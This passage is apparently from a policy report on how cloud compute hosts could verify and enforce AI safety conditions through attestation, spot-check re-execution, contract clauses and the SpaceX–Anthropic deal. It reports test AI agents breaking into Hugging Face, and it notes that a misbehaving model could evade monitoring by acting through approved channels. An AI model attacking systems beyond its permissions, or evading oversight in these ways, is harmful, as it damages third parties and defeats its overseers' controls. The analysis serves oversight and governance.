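2. The developer loads its encrypted weights into the enclave, which decrypts them and runs the tests.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the hash of the program, the hash of the weights and the word "completed".
4. The host checks the signature. Later, it allows the developer to serve only a model whose weights have the same hash, which the serving machines confirm with signed statements of their own.

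The host receives two fingerprints and one word. It does not see the weights, the test questions or the score, unless the contract also requires a pass.

The signed statement doesn't show whether the tests were any good, and it doesn't cover copies of the model at other hosts. Even a tiny update changes the hash, so the contract would have to specify how much a developer may alter a model before it needs new tests. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and that researchers had explored them less for training than for testing finished models.

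Another method is to repeat a small part of the work and check whether the results match. The developer keeps a record of each job and gives the host or an independent verifier only the record's hash, so the developer can't change the record afterwards. The verifier then picks some jobs at random and has a protected machine run them again.

A verifier can catch rare violations by checking relatively few jobs at random. If a share *p* of the recorded jobs breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a developer that breaks the rules in one job out of every 1,000, almost regardless of the size of the data centre.

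The risk depends on how much damage the remaining 0.1% could do. On a cluster of 220,000 chips, 0.1% of the work is roughly what 220 chips can do. That is far too little to train a leading model, but it may be enough to run several copies of one. The formula also assumes that every check on a bad job finds the problem and that the developer has recorded all its jobs, since an unrecorded job can't be sampled.

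### MIRI's low-trust design

Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tries to close that gap. MIRI is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya designed the system for rival states such as the United States and China, which would not trust each other's chips or chip manufacturers, so he avoids relying on secure enclaves. He also considers total compute too coarse a measure, because it reveals little about whether a country is following rules on which models may run and for what purposes.

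His design puts the machines inside a guarded perimeter and watches the cables that cross it:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy all the traffic that enters and leaves. They send the verifier only hashes, while the operator keeps the readable data.
2. The verifier later picks hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
3. The operator feeds that data into an isolated room of computers on its own site. The room contains at least three separate systems: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
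4. Each system runs the work again, compares the output with the record and checks it against the agreed rules.
5. If the systems agree, they release a very short answer, such as "no problem" or the hashes of the suspicious data.

Unrecorded or falsely recorded work would still produce traffic, which the operator would have to explain. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. For $30 billion of hardware, 1% is $300 million.

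A reader commenting on the web version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, objected to re-running computations. To repeat a computation exactly, every part of the software must behave identically each time, including parts from outside companies that don't allow inspection. The reader expected this requirement to slow down most work, harmless or not, which would give developers a strong reason to move serious work to unmonitored machines.

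Cankaya replied that exact repetition is already normal for inference. In his own tests, results varied only when the order of certain calculations depended on which finished first. He added that developers have their own reasons to want repeatable results, such as more stable training.

The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all earlier steps and it is harder to do spot checks with little compute. The reader also argued that faster software wouldn't solve the problem of false alarms. If they are frequent, the verifier will gradually learn to ignore alarms, and a cheater won't need to avoid detection. Cankaya acknowledges that an alarm doesn't show whether the cause is cheating or a fault, and his paper leaves the process for investigating alarms largely open. He suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until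 methods for training are ready.

Work moving elsewhere is a bigger concern for a single independent host than for a treaty, which could cover all the known data centres in the countries that sign it. In other respects the host's job is easier, because it may own the machines, it isn't up against an intelligence service, and its customers already trust the chip makers enough to put their most valuable models on the chips. Signed statements from enclaves are probably good enough here, and much cheaper than three sets of computers in a guarded room.

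### Which safety conditions a host could check

Five kinds of safety condition come up often, and a host's records are of very different use for each.

| Condition | What the host's own records show | What has to come from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on the size of a training run | A ceiling on the operations, and probably whether the work looks like training | Records from the developer's other hosts |
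| Completed evaluation | Nothing | A report from the evaluator, or a signed statement from an enclave |
| Security of model weights | The host's own locks, staff access and software; unusually large outgoing transfers | Audits of the developer's offices and of copies elsewhere |
| Limits on use inside the developer | That some inference is running | The developer's logs, or an evaluator working inside the company |
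| Conduct of AI agents | Outgoing connections, and complaints from outsiders | The developer's logs and reports from victims |

Run size is the best candidate for a condition that the host checks by itself. A host could make an evaluation requirement almost as easy to check by stating in the contract that no customer may use more than, say, 5 × 10²⁵ operations in a quarter unless a certificate from a named evaluator is on file. The host would then need only the certificate and a running total of the customer's operations. It would sometimes demand a certificate from a customer that was only running inference, but that may be acceptable because the rule leaves little room for dispute.

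A host can confirm the measures it runs itself to secure model weights, but not those its customer runs. It can also watch for large data transfers, since the weights of a very large model take up terabytes and written answers to users take up very little. Developers routinely move weights between hosts, so a large transfer is only a reason to ask the customer about it.

Internal use is harder for a host to identify. A developer may give a new model to its own engineers months before releasing it, and some of the risks begin then. An engineer's request looks much like a paying customer's, and only someone with access to the developer's systems could reliably tell them apart.

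Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as by writing and running programs. A host can see that an agent's machine has contacted an outside server, but usually not whether the agent had permission to do so. Cankaya's design might not help either, because, as another commenter pointed out, a misbehaving model could act entirely through approved channels, and its traffic would then match its records. The commenter also noted that random checks may not deter a model, since they deter only someone who cares about getting caught.

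### What pooled reporting would add

Leading developers use several hosts, and a developer can split a training run between them, running the parts one after another. Suppose it trains a model for five days on a cluster like the one above, copies the partly trained weights to a second host for another five days, and finishes with five days at a third. Each host counts 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but the total is 1.14 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold.

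Heim and colleagues recommend that hosts record the rate of computing as well as the total. Each host in the example would notice that its customer was computing fast enough to pass 10²⁶ operations in 13 days, even though the customer left after five days. If all three hosts sent their figures to one body, it could add them up and look for a large data transfer out of one host followed by a similar one into the next.

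Simply adding up a developer's operations across hosts would often mislead, because a developer that serves millions of users from several hosts could pass 10²⁶ operations in a month without training anything. The hosts would have to report how much of the work looked like training. As Rahman and Tajdari point out, catching a training run split between hosts depends on each host classifying its own share correctly. If one host mistakes its share for inference, the training total will be too low.

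Coverage would also be a problem, because the pool would need the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute. They would have to share figures about their customers, some of whom are also their rivals, and those figures could reveal when a developer is about to finish a new model. An independent body could keep the figures private and publish only warnings, but it would still have no data on developer-owned sites or hosts that refused to join.

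### The Hugging Face breach

In an attack lasting from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which stores AI models and data for others to download. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

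The victim made the breach public, and the developer traced it to its own agents four days later. In the public account, no compute host raised the alarm or stopped the machines. A host may have helped privately, but its ordinary records probably would not have revealed the attack. The agents were running on a finished model, so a limit on training would not have applied. Several hundred agents are a small load for a company that serves millions of users. AI developers routinely connect to Hugging Face to download models and data, so the connections themselves would not have looked strange.

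A host might have been more useful after the attack. It knows which customer was using which machine and network address, and when, and it may keep records of outgoing connections. If the attack came from the host's addresses, Hugging Face could have sent it a list of them on 16 July, and the host might have identified the customer within hours instead of days. It could then have paused the machines involved while OpenAI investigated. To do that, it would have needed connection records that went back far enough, staff to answer the complaint, and a contract that let it act on an outsider's evidence before anybody proved who was responsible.

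## Contract terms for suspending or ending service

A host would have needed a contract that let it act before anyone had proved who was responsible in order to pause OpenAI's machines after the Hugging Face breach. Most compute contracts let the host suspend a customer in some circumstances, but hosts wrote those terms mainly to deal with unpaid bills, hacking and spam. The most prominent attempt to attach a safety condition to a large compute deal involved SpaceX and Anthropic, and the public has seen that condition only in a social media post.

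### The working parts of a compute contract

A contract to rent a computing cluster normally includes an acceptable-use policy, which lists things the customer may not do with the machines, such as breaking into other people's computers. A safety condition would fit most naturally in this policy. Hosts often reserve the right to change the policy later, although a developer renting a cluster for three years at $100 million a month would probably insist on a say in any change.

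A suspension right lets the host stop service temporarily while the contract stays in force. This is usually the host's fastest remedy, because the host may need only a reasonable belief that the customer is causing harm.

Termination ends the contract and normally takes longer than suspension. If one side commits a material (serious) breach, the other sends written notice, and the side at fault then has a fixed time, commonly 30 days, to correct or "cure" the problem. Safety breaches can be hard to cure. A developer that skipped a required evaluation can run it late, but it can't undo a finished training run, so the contract should specify what would count as a cure. Many contracts also let one or both sides end the agreement by giving notice, even if there has been no breach.

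Large compute contracts are often take-or-pay, so the customer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. If the developer in the example promises to spend $3.6 billion over three years and spends only $3 billion, it owes the other $600 million as a "true-up". The contract should also settle whether the customer owes rent while the host has suspended service, since either the developer pays for machines it can't use or the host loses rent by enforcing its own condition.

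Service credits are discounts for downtime. A host that promises 99.9% availability may be offline for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it misses that target, it might owe the customer 10% of the monthly bill, or $10 million here. Losing ten days of training to a mistaken suspension would probably cost a developer more than that, and it would have to sue for the rest. A liability cap limits what the developer can win, often to the previous 12 months' fees. Here that would be $1.2 billion, still enough to make a host hesitate to suspend anyone on uncertain evidence.

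The contract also names a dispute forum, usually a court or an arbitration panel. A full case can take more than a year. Unless a judge grants an emergency order, the side that controls the machines decides whether they keep running in the meantime. Construction contracts handle a similar problem with an adjudicator, who makes a quick decision that both sides must follow until a court or arbitrator decides the case. British law normally gives a construction adjudicator 28 days. Compute contracts could use the same arrangement, though 28 days is a long time in a training run.

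Hosts' published terms already give them wide powers to suspend or end service. The 2025 version of Amazon's standard cloud agreement let the company suspend a customer immediately on notice if it determined that the customer had broken the agreement, posed a security risk or could expose Amazon to legal liability. Google's standard terms gave customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy, with exceptions for urgent cases. Either company could also end the agreement without a reason on 30 days' notice.

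Neoclouds that build data centres with borrowed money tend to want firmer commitments from customers. When CoreWeave went public in 2025, it reported that nearly all its revenue came from take-or-pay contracts, typically lasting two to five years. SpaceX's terms are somewhere in between. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX describes its cloud contracts as typically running for three years and allowing either side to leave on 90 days' notice.

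A host with Amazon's suspension right would need little else to enforce a safety condition in its acceptable-use policy. But a leading developer negotiates its own contract, using the standard terms only as a starting point.

### SpaceX's deal with Anthropic

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026).

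Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote on X that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before and was impressed by their efforts to make sure Claude is good for humanity. In another post, he offered compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps", but said SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) quotes both posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*. He presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

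Neither company appears to have confirmed that the contract contains such a right. SpaceX's share prospectus of 20 May, in the passage that Willison reproduces, described a more ordinary one that would let either party end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The passage does not mention harm or safety.

Musk's account of how long the deal would last also seemed to conflict with the prospectus. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up three years of monthly payments. About a week later, Musk called the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and wrote that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus "for years", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

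SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, mostly resolves this. Neither side could give notice during the first three months. Three months plus 90 days' notice comes to about six months, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* points out. So Musk gave the shortest time the deal could last, and the prospectus gave the longest. The difference in money is large, since six months at the full rate comes to $7.5 billion.

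Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it "might need the compute back at some point". He also said it might take the compute back if capacity became "super tight", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic's $45B AI Compute Deal*. The 90-day notice right applies equally to these commercial reasons and to harm to humanity.

#### Why the contract is not public

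US securities rules generally require a company to publish any contract its business substantially depends on. On 29 May, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that it didn't have to file them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, they argued that SpaceX could easily find another use for the capacity, and that a contract either side could leave on 90 days' notice was "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

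Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, compare the contract, then worth about $15 billion a year, with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. They argue that SpaceX can't present the deal as central when it sells shares and as ordinary when it decides what to file.

Outsiders can't read the contract to check whether it contains Musk's condition. The notice clause is the only exit right that both companies have described publicly, and SpaceX relies mainly on that clause to argue for keeping the other terms private. Even if the contract had been filed, the condition might have been blacked out, since SEC rules let companies redact confidential terms that they consider immaterial.

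#### A larger deal with a longer lock-in

Anthropic and SpaceX amended the agreements several times between May and October. By June the agreements covered about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus II. The later terms come from Anthropic's share prospectus, published on 26 October.

| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, from about December 2026 |
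| Maximum total | About $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Latest end date | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| When either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November without changing these terms, according to Infobae. The $120.5 billion is a maximum based on neither side leaving early, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* also points out.

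Press accounts differ on the earliest exit dates because the prospectus gives the month each lock-in ends but not the day. Cape Fear Advisors counts from the start of each month and gets early April and the end of May 2027. Infobae counts from the end of each month and gets late April and late June. Either could be right. If both agreements ran from December until the end of June, Anthropic would pay at most about $22 billion over that period, or 18% of the ceiling.

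The new lock-in weakens Musk's claim that SpaceX can take the compute back. SpaceX could have given notice from about August under the June terms, but under the amended terms it has to wait until January 2027. Until then, it would need another ground in the contract, such as a material breach. Unless the contract has a separate safety clause, SpaceX gave up the freedom to leave for several months in return for a bigger deal.

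Anthropic may be the party that ends its contract with SpaceX. It bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that this cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. It plans to replace such compute as its own dedicated sites open. Cape Fear Advisors assume that Anthropic would drop the SpaceX contract first, although Anthropic does not name SpaceX as the supplier.

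On 11 November, an account on X shared what it called a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts. According to the summary, the SpaceX contract would not continue beyond mid-2027. Neither company confirmed it. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite to happen. Infobae had seen no report of a cancellation notice.

SpaceX's other reported compute customers are Google and Reflection AI, and Musk has said it is talking to more companies. He addressed his post about reclaiming compute to AI companies in general, but nobody seems to have reported a safety condition in the Google or Reflection AI deals either.

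### Anthropic's terms with its other suppliers

Anthropic can leave SpaceX far more easily than it can leave its other large suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft from the prospectus as amended on 2 November. Cape Fear Advisors describe the conditions attached to several smaller suppliers.

| Supplier | Commitment | Reported ways out |
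| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Mostly non-cancellable, except for a serious breach that goes uncorrected |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | A material breach by Amazon that it fails to cure |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | A breach by Microsoft, or late delivery, for the undelivered capacity only |
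| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side after the lock-in |
| Broadcom | Five-year chip leases | Default |
| Lambda | Includes $34.9 billion for one site | That part ends if Lambda fails to secure its lease on the site |
| Nscale | Multi-year compute | Nscale must make its best efforts to obtain financing |
| AMD | Chips | Conditions on price, financing and capacity |

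Some widely quoted totals don't show this difference. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That figure is the sum of SpaceX's entire $120.5 billion and the minimums for the other three, using the $114.5 billion that Anthropic first reported for Google. "At least" is wrong for SpaceX, because most of its share could disappear in the spring of 2027.

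Reuters reported in September that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic then expected to spend was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The SpaceX deal may account for most of the other 20%, which is about $104 billion, because the confidential prospectus behind the Reuters report put that deal at $84.5 billion.

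The published summaries mainly describe how Anthropic could leave, and don't settle whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft could suspend Anthropic for breaking an acceptable-use policy. A "non-cancellable" contract could still allow suspension, because a host may have the right to suspend a customer that has no right to leave.

A long take-or-pay contract could help a host impose safety conditions. A tenant that can cancel on 90 days' notice can leave if it dislikes a condition, but if Anthropic moved its work away from Amazon to avoid one, it would still owe Amazon the rest of its $110 billion commitment.

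The host and the developer have to agree on the safety conditions when they sign. Amazon's contract runs until 2036, and a host with terms that long could be left enforcing an outdated compute threshold for years. Short contracts allow new conditions at each renewal, but the developer can also leave then.

Microsoft's contract with Anthropic lets Anthropic cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver and keep the rest. A safety clause could follow this precedent and remove only some of the capacity, while the rest of the service continues.

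### Ending a contract without giving a reason

A host's right to end the contract on notice looks attractive as a safety measure because the host doesn't have to define danger, collect evidence or persuade an arbitrator. It sends a letter and gets its machines back 90 days later. US courts usually enforce such clauses as written, so the developer would have little chance of stopping the termination.

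But the right to give notice doesn't oblige SpaceX to use it. SpaceX could give notice because Anthropic had skipped an evaluation, because another customer offered a higher price, or because it wanted the chips for Grok. It could also see strong evidence of danger and keep renting the chips to Anthropic. None of these choices would break the notice clause, and no outside party could use the clause to force SpaceX to act.

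A developer that receives a termination notice doesn't learn from it what it has to do. It also gains nothing by complying unless the host promises to withdraw the notice, so the notice mostly gives it a reason to look for another host. If the host instead suspends service until an evaluator files a report, the developer has a clear reason to get the evaluation done.

A host that ends service without giving a reason also creates no record of how it applies its safety standards. Even if it is acting for safety, its lawyers may advise it to say nothing, and if it does cite safety, its rivals and former customer may suspect that it had a better offer.

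The notice period is also much too long for an emergency. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, a cluster of 220,000 chips performs 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days, so it could complete nearly seven training runs of that size during 90 days' notice. Under the amended SpaceX terms, a host that discovered a problem in November 2026 could not have ended either agreement by notice before April 2027.

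The right to end service without proving a breach is probably still worth having as a last resort. A host that has lost all confidence in a customer should be able to leave eventually.

### Could anybody enforce the "harm humanity" condition?

A usable safety condition needs a trigger, evidence, a decision-maker, a chance to cure the breach and a remedy. The only public wording of Musk's condition is one sentence in a social media post, which covers very little of this.

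The trigger is that the AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Suppose criminals use Claude to write software that shuts down a hospital for a day. This harms patients, but it is debatable whether it harms humanity, and Anthropic could argue that the criminals, not Claude, carried out the action. A narrow reading would count only a catastrophe, by which time it would be too late, while a broad reading would probably already cover any chatbot with many millions of users.

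The wording would also not cover the breaches that a host can check most easily. If Anthropic began a large training run without a required evaluation, nobody would have been harmed yet, so SpaceX would have no grounds to act.

Musk didn't specify what evidence SpaceX would need. The company could rely on a court judgment, a report from an evaluator or a newspaper article. Its own records would rarely be enough, since a host normally can't see what a model is doing for users.

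Musk also did not say who would decide. If Willison is right that Musk would decide himself, Anthropic can't easily predict the outcome. IBTimes UK reports that in February 2026 Musk accused Anthropic's AI of hating several groups of people and called this "misanthropic and evil". In May, after meeting with the company, he was happy to rent it a data centre. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but he has not published a test that Anthropic would have failed in February and passed in May. SpaceX also trains a rival model, which would make any decision against Anthropic harder to trust.

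Under the terms described in the post, Anthropic gets no chance to fix a breach, for example by withdrawing a model or adding a safeguard. The only remedy is to take back the compute, apparently all of it. That would be an absurd response to a small breach, so a small breach would probably bring no response. Taking back the compute would also cut off users who had done nothing wrong.

Vague wording keeps a developer from staying just inside a limit, because the developer doesn't know where the limit is. It can also cover dangers in 2029 that a list written in 2026 would miss. A contract can instead deal with both problems through regular reviews and a narrow emergency power, which would be easier to defend before an arbitrator than a vague term like "harm humanity".

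### A clause that could work

The following clause would put the recurring example, an outside evaluation before a large training run, into a contract. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The developer may not perform more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations in a quarter on the host's machines unless a named evaluator has filed a certificate. The certificate confirms that the evaluator has tested the developer's latest model and that the developer has dealt with any danger above an agreed level. Machines that the developer has registered for serving the public don't count towards the limit.
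2. The host relies on its usage and power records, the evaluator's certificates and signed statements from the hardware. It does not read the developer's code, data or weights.
3. When the developer reaches 80% of the limit without a certificate, the host notifies the developer and the evaluator.
4. If the developer passes the limit without a certificate, the host accepts no new training jobs. Jobs already running have 48 hours to save their work and stop.
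5. After 48 hours, the host reduces the developer's capacity to the machines registered for the public plus 10% of the others.
6. If there is still no certificate after 30 days, or if the developer disguises training as something else, the host suspends everything except the service to the public.
7. Models that the public already uses keep running at their normal capacity throughout. If the evaluator reports that one of them is causing serious harm, the host may order the developer to withdraw that model for up to 72 hours, and may switch off the machines that serve it if the developer refuses. Any longer stop needs the adjudicator's approval.
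8. An adjudicator whom neither side controls settles any dispute within five working days. The host's measures stay in force until then, and either side may go to court afterwards.
9. The developer keeps paying rent, but the rent for idle machines goes into a blocked account. The host receives it if it was right to act, and the developer gets it back if not. The host may not rent those machines to anybody else in the meantime.
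10. A host that follows these steps in good faith owes nothing beyond that refund, even if the adjudicator finds that it made a mistake.
11. When the evaluator files the certificate, the host restores full service within 24 hours.
12. Neither side may use its right to leave without a reason while a breach is open. Both publish this clause and a short record of every time the host uses it.

If the developer used all 220,000 chips in the cluster described earlier for one unevaluated training run, the chips would perform about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day.

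| Time since the run started | What happens | Operations so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.3 days | The host sends a notice | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.6 days | The run passes the limit; no new training jobs | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 8.6 days | The run stops and the host reduces capacity | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 38.6 days | The host suspends everything except the service to the public | 6.5 × 10²⁵ from the stopped run |

The run stops at 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the contract had only a 90-day notice clause, the same cluster could have reached about 6.8 × 10²⁶. A standard 30-day cure period would also have been too long, because the cluster would have passed 10²⁶ operations more than two weeks before it ended. The developer has barely a day between the notice and the limit, so a sensible developer would get its certificate before starting. If the host were wrong, the developer would lose about a week of training waiting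 for the adjudicator, but it would keep its saved work.

Step 5 leaves the developer 10% of capacity because an evaluation needs computing power. If the host took away every machine, the developer might be unable to cure the breach. On this cluster, 10% is up to 22,000 chips, which should be plenty for testing a model but would make training a leading one very slow. The host would still have to check that the developer wasn't using the chips for training.

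The protection for public inference is mainly for users, such as businesses, schools and hospitals that have built the model into their work. It also makes the threat of suspension more credible, because a host that can enforce a training rule only by disconnecting millions of people will probably never enforce it.

The protection creates a loophole, because a developer might register far more machines as serving the public than it needs and train on the spare ones. The host could compare the registered number with recent traffic and look for the regular rise and fall in power use that training produces. A developer could disguise that pattern, but doing so is expensive.

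Some evaluators are starting to get the necessary access. Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems, according to IBTimes UK. People in that position could confirm that a test took place without the host seeing the model. Anthropic can keep specified confidential information from them, so a contract should bar the company from withholding the facts that the certificate covers.

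The clause would need to fit the custody arrangement. With a bare-metal lease, the host can't refuse individual jobs, so before turning off any machines it would need to know which ones the developer had registered for the public. At an Anthropic Direct site, the chips' owner and its lenders would also have to agree to the clause. They might accept it more readily if the developer kept paying rent into a blocked account, though they would still worry about a long dispute.

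The clause doesn't stop a developer from continuing a run elsewhere with its saved weights. It could require the developer to tell its other hosts about an open breach, but those hosts would need similar clauses before they could act on it. The evaluator could propose a new compute limit each year, and the adjudicator could decide if the parties disagreed. The hardest part would probably be agreeing on what counts as a danger "above an agreed level", since that depends on tests that evaluators are still developing.

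A developer might agree to such a clause, since Anthropic has already accepted a contract that SpaceX can end for any reason from early 2027. This clause is milder, because the developer knows the rule in advance and can keep its machines by following it.

However, Anthropic badly needed compute when it signed with SpaceX. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports that Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, has called compute the bottleneck "for all of our progress". Anthropic also gained the same freedom to leave that SpaceX did. A developer with better alternatives could refuse the clause or ask for lower rent in return for accepting it.

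## The bargaining power of the largest customers

A developer that provides a third of a host's revenue can easily refuse a safety clause, because the host may not survive without the rent. But the developer also needs the machines, and in late 2026 it would have struggled to replace them. Which side gives way depends on what each would lose if they stopped doing business.

### How much hosts depend on one customer

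A host can depend on one customer for most of its current revenue but for much less of its backlog, which is what customers have signed up to pay in future. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave's largest customer supplied 67% of its revenue, according to Sean (2026) in *Customer Concentration, Explained*, which reproduces the company's own table. Yet no customer made up more than 35% of its backlog, according to Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025), an automated summary of the company's results call. CoreWeave had therefore already signed enough other business to need its largest customer less later.

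A year later, CoreWeave's largest customer supplied 30% of its revenue and the next largest 24%. CoreWeave identifies these customers only by letters, which it may reassign each quarter, so the table doesn't show whether the customer that once supplied 67% is still among them. At Nebius, another neocloud, the largest customer supplied 33%.

SpaceX received 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from one customer, reportedly Anthropic, and 16.6% from another, which Infobae suggests may be the US government's agencies combined. SpaceX's dependence on Anthropic will probably grow. Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, which is due to start around December 2026. SpaceX's whole AI division earned about $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*.

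Oracle (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $19.3 billion and a backlog of $664 billion but did not break down either figure by customer. Its contract with OpenAI is worth about $300 billion, or up to 45% of the backlog. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's current revenue is much smaller. OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, mostly with Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Even all $45 billion would be 16% of Microsoft's $282 billion revenue in the year to June 2025.

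| Host | Largest customer's share of revenue | Backlog | Largest customer's share of backlog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | 34.5% | Unclear | Unclear |
| CoreWeave | 30% | $132.5 billion | At most 35% in November 2025 |
| Oracle | Not in its results release | $664 billion | Up to 45% |
| Microsoft | Probably under 16% | $625 billion in December 2025 | About 45% |

If OpenAI left, Microsoft would lose a lot of expected growth but could still pay its bills. CoreWeave might not be able to if it lost its largest customer.

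### Checking the $1.57 trillion total

The dependence looks even greater in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), which counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic.

Much of the tracker's total for Anthropic matches the company's share prospectus. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft ($276.2 billion) and the Broadcom chip leases ($161.2 billion) add up to $437.4 billion, within 1% of the $441.7 billion that the tracker marks as non-cancellable. The rest is less certain. The tracker counts contracts at face value, including spending ceilings, so it presumably includes all $120.5 billion of the SpaceX deal, although either side can leave in 2027.

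OpenAI's total is harder to check because it hasn't published a prospectus. AIStockWire relied on announcements and suppliers' filings, which don't show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of the contracts. That sum seems to be three deals: $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon (the tracker's $248 billion for Amazon, less Anthropic's $110 billion). So the public doesn't know the exit terms for about 94% of OpenAI's total. Oracle's published backlog is large enough to include a $300 billion contract, but the release doesn't show that it does.

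The 89% is a share of the AI compute contracts on one list. It doesn't measure how much hosts depend on the two developers, because hosts have many other customers. The developers' share of the hosts' total backlog is more useful. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for roughly half of the $2 trillion combined backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle in spring 2026, according to The Decoder, which cited a report by The Information.

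The same report put Anthropic's deal with Google at about $200 billion, more than 40% of Google's $460 billion backlog. The prospectus later gave a minimum of $121.3 billion, which would be 26% of that backlog. The $200 billion and $121.3 billion figures may cover different things, since Anthropic also expects to pay $125–150 billion for further chip capacity from Google and other providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

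### What gives a customer power

CoreWeave shows how much harm a departing customer could do. A customer that provided 30% of its quarterly revenue would account for $1.1 billion, more than five times CoreWeave's operating income of $207 million. If that customer left, some costs would fall, but not the interest, of which CoreWeave paid $846 million in the third quarter.

Neoclouds often sign a contract with a developer, then borrow against it to buy the chips. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said contracts give lenders "something concrete to lend against", as CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* reports. The company owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September and planned to spend $37–39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, about three times its expected revenue. If a large customer left, CoreWeave would lose both rent and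 part of the security for its loans, just when it needed to borrow more.

Even a temporary suspension could worry lenders. CoreWeave counts future payments in its backlog only if it delivers the service and keeps it available. A host that switches off a customer's machines might not meet those conditions, so the contract should count the service as available during a justified safety suspension.

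Musk wrote that debt markets had almost completely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, Infobae reports. He has an interest in saying this because he runs a competing host that has revenue from rockets and satellites. CoreWeave was planning another loan in November and expected it to receive an investment-grade rating, according to Mint's *Why this American stock skyrocketed 25% but plunged 6% later*.

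Customers also pay for some construction directly. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. Prepayments covered $11.36 billion of the $28.5 billion Oracle spent on equipment and buildings in one quarter, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. A customer that has paid in advance has more to lose by leaving, but it can refuse to prepay for the next building.

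Much of the growth also comes from existing customers. Sean notes that they accounted for about 90% of CoreWeave's revenue increase over the year. A customer can therefore punish a host without cancelling anything, by placing its next order elsewhere.

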